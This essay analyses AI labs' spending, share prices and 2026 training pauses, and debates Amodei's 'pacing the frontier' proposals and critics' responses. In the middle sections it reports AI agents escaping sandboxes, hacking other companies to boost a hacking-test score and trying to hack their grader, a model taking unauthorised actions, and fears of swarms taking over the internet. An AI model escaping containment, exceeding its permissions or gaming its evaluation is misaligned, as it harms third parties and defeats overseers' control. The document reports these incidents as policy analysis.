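A company that spends $900 billion on computing expects AI to be important, but it may not expect AGI. If Anthropic's revenue doubled from its third-quarter rate and then stopped growing, it would be about $136 billion a year. That would cover the average computing bill up to 2030 and leave a little for staff and everything else. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so Anthropic could double it without AGI, by selling somewhat better versions of today's models to more companies.

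By Amodei's account, Anthropic bases its orders on a pessimistic forecast, so they would be much the same whether his central forecast was for revenue to double or to rise a hundredfold. The orders therefore don't show that Anthropic privately expects no more than a doubling. Their size is good evidence that the company expects strong demand even if things go badly, but poor evidence of when it expects AGI.

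How Anthropic uses its computing is more informative. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing to research and develop future models. A company that expected little further improvement in its models would not spend this way. The spending fits Amodei's belief that the next few generations will be far more capable. But competition would produce much the same pattern, since customers can leave as soon as a rival releases a better model.

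The share price suggests that investors are less confident than Amodei. According to Patel, workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year. If powerful AI brought Anthropic just 1% of that in profit, or $500 billion a year, the share price would value the whole company at only three years' profit. Investors who were sure of that outcome by 2028 should have paid several times more. They may doubt the date, or they may believe it but expect competition to push prices down, governments to take a large share, or other companies to win. Like the level of interest rates, the share price is good evidence that investors are not certain that AGI is near, but it can't show how likely they think it is.

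## Whether the labs slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted the training of their most advanced models in 2026, usually after AI agents had broken out of a test or taken unauthorised actions. The only exception was the last delay, at Anthropic in November, which the company said was not prompted by such an incident.

### From a promise to a proposal

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

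The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic instead proposed that frontier labs build a shared mechanism for slowing or temporarily stopping development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily by itself, but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. A pause that worked would need agreement among several well-funded labs, rules for starting and ending it, somebody to oversee it, and a way for each lab to confirm that its rivals had stopped. None of this existed, so Anthropic offered to bring companies and governments together to discuss it.

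Anthropic could have lost its lead by keeping its old promise. Under the new proposal, it gives up nothing and can keep building until its rivals agree. A conditional offer can still be useful, because in a trust dilemma a reliable way of checking on rivals could change what all the labs do.

In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies asked for much the same in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, because "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one lab from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down. A company has more reason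 to help its staff petition for limits on its own work if the limits would bind every rival too.

### Pauses after agents escaped

By then OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a locked test environment, and reached the open internet. They hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their score on a test of hacking skill. According to Axios, Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

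OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Besides the Hugging Face incident, it cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It set out plans to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

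OpenAI launched Astra 16 days later. That didn't break any promise, because the pause applied to training and Astra was presumably already trained. A lab that pauses training gives up revenue from future models but can keep selling the ones it has. OpenAI did close its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to new subscribers in September, but that was because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

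Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents at the company reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

Despite OpenAI's repairs, its agents escaped from a secure sandbox again on the weekend of 19 September, and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Two days after that report, OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't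 quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These are the main delays of the year:

| When | Lab | What it delayed | What prompted the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Training of frontier models | Agents hacked other companies |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, one involving Mythos 5 |
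| September | OpenAI | Training of its most powerful models | Agents escaped again |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' security concerns |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Amodei |

The labs do stop when something goes visibly wrong, even when stopping sets them back. This is more than many critics expected, but stopping after a failure offers little protection if the first one is irreparable. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but a lab that waits for an incident before slowing down is relying on the early ones being that mild.

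Google DeepMind and xAI are missing from the table. When Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan counted it as only the second leading lab to disclose one, after OpenAI. Hassabis and Musk have both spoken in favour of slowing down together, but that doesn't commit their companies to anything until there is an agreement to join. Tadepalli has noted that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public releases. This would be expected if its rivals were slowing down and it was not, though it may simply have had a good year.

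### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, he wrote, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same motives might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

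Neither reason depends on when AGI arrives. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 could still agree with both, because a swarm of agents can do great harm without being able to do every office job.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would not have known how to use the extra time. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment fails, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause rests on the same idea, that extra time is more useful once models are more capable.

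His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to check that both sides comply.

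Pacing, in his sense, means that companies take long enough to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have. It does not require labs to stop training models.

Altman and Musk responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Hassabis and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, backed the plan within hours. Parekh also reports that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it, and that Washington then called it a hoax. But by November the White House had published an accord on superintelligence that recommended steps like the first one across the industry, and had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

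### What Anthropic did in November

In a follow-up essay published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief in safety.

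This time Amodei announced some delays. The best known is to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it.

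After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it from the first day. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

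Amodei wants the law to require more than his own company is doing. He proposes that frontier labs assess the risks whenever they begin to train a model or use it internally, and that government agencies or licensed testers examine the model. Outside evaluators would work inside every lab, and the government could block a dangerous model even before its release. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

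Anthropic has adopted a wait about a fifth as long as the one its chief executive recommends for everybody. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to keep pace with one another and satisfy investors. This is consistent with a lab that would accept a strict rule for everyone but fears being the only one to follow it.

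On the same day, OpenAI published an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes their two principles, which are that the limits should be "evolving" and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before moving past each new threshold of ability. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

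His reading is harsh, but an evolving limit restrains a company only if someone else decides how it changes. The proposed measure is also a problem. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Anyone with access to the model can calculate it, but as with the scaling laws, nobody knows which score corresponds to a given ability. A limit on perplexity would therefore be precise, but nobody would know how much danger it allowed.

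### What the delay cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much in the autumn, so Anthropic may have lost little time relative to its closest rival.

The financial cost of a six-week delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic owes about $71 billion in the year to September 2027, mostly for computing, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. The delay wasted less than that because Anthropic kept using its chips for other research and to serve customers. Lost growth could matter more, since revenue in Amodei's bankruptcy example was only five weeks late. Anthropic can risk a six-week delay partly because it based its computing orders on a pessimistic forecast.

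Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, so the rise added about

$1.5 trillion × 14.57 ÷ 83 ≈ $260 billion

to its value. Shares move for many reasons, and these had fallen below $83 the week before. Still, investors who thought the delay would cost Anthropic its lead should have sold. They may have concluded that more caution would prevent an expensive accident or make harsh regulation less likely. They may also have thought the delay too short to matter.

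One reader questioned whether the pause Anthropic announced was a real delay. A lab that has just finished pretraining a set of models needs time to refine them anyway, and could call that time a pause. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception. Outside evaluators working inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

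### How much time the steps buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long each step would delay dangerous AI. The last column compares his median estimates with one year, the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain.

| Step | Median delay | Share of one extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | Under 1% |
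| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work | 4–8% |
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 17–42% |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all of them are very uncertain. Six weeks of delay would gain only two or three days because Anthropic continued its research, and the run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

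The 14-day wait also buys less than 14 days per model, because the lab still has its previous model. Suppose that each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. During the wait, the lab does 14 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken

14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days

with the new model. It has lost only 2.3 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, it would lose seven.

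Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, which still appalls him. With the figures above, the delay would be only 14 days if each generation sped up research by 20%, or 42 days if each doubled it.

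These sums leave out one advantage of a waiting period, which is that it has more effect as the feedback loop speeds up. A 14-day wait would barely slow a lab that trains a new frontier model every three months, but a lab whose AI could produce a successor in a week would take three times as long over each generation. If each generation had to use the one before it, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast training became, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. A fixed wait therefore rules out the ever-shorter generations that Ord's runaway to infinity requires.

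This works only if the rule covers every improvement. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's legal version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could make many small improvements, none of them significant by itself, and never have to wait. Lifland says he generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every incremental improvement, so his figures for that wait are close to the largest effect it could have.

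These delays are small compared with the labs' timelines. Amodei has said that powerful AI is likely within a year or two, and that a dangerous swarm could be six to 12 months away. The AI Futures Project's methods of dating a superhuman AI researcher differ by more than a year, so nobody could tell from the arrival date whether a lab had waited the extra two weeks. Even Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today, would want a longer delay. If launching today carried a 20% risk, which is within Amodei's range, the best pause in Bostrom's model would be between four months and 1.3 years for AGI dates within the next five years.

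But that pause would come once AGI existed, and nothing prevents Anthropic from waiting longer later. Amodei says the 14 days may grow. Lifland welcomes the experiment partly as practice, since a lab that has never kept to a waiting period may find it hard to start with a long one when competition is most intense.

### Stopping alone

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, without conditions. Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have replied to him.

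The commenter on StanislavKrym's post who compared the delay with OpenAI's also argued against stopping alone. If things have about an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60% with somebody else, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out, even though a 20% risk is terrible.

The second half of SURA is meant to answer this. If the leading lab stopped and said why, governments and rivals might stop as well. Suppose that things would go well with a probability of 95% if everybody stopped until the work was safer. Stopping alone is then the better choice if the chance that the others follow is above

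(80 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60) ≈ 57%.

That is a lot to expect of a single gesture. But the required chance depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If there were a 75% chance of things going well when another lab led, the required chance would fall to 25%. Every lab has reason to overestimate how much safer it is than the others.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the project would have American labs resume, but only as fast as they had to. Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little in the second essay about international agreements. Lifland thinks making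 the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is 12 months at most. If he is right, a slowdown by the United States alone could not last long enough.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. An inspector can count chips, but deciding whether a model is safe enough takes judgement. Lifland says decisions to block models will remain contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

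### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to who makes these decisions. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but calls the September plan a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race. A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, and Amodei wrote that it would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

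Karpf has little faith in embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it. Without that requirement, Karpf expects something more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and matching that pay would probably mean relying on money from people with a stake in the company.

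In the November essay, Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier lab and to let the government block a model. He adds that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, and that companies which comply should still be liable for harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that only wanted to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for either. But none of this is law yet, so Anthropic can still end its experiments whenever it likes.

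Mowshowitz is more critical of the strategy behind them. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a successful lab with good safety practices pushes other labs to copy those practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in a race that spreads those standards and brings superintelligence closer.

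Many others have lost patience with Anthropic. In a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety and released on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others said that it was "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, observed that the November delay came amid growing criticism from a safety community that Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. That criticism may have influenced the timing, although Anthropic had evidently decided on the delay before it was due to begin pretraining.

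The best evidence on whether outside evaluators can be independent is METR's review, published on 20 October, of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true. But it described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it doubted that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. An evaluator that Anthropic had captured is unlikely to have written this, though METR cannot make the company act on it.

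METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or safeguards. That reason will no longer hold once models become capable enough. Two weeks later, METR estimated that those models were improving almost twice as fast as before.
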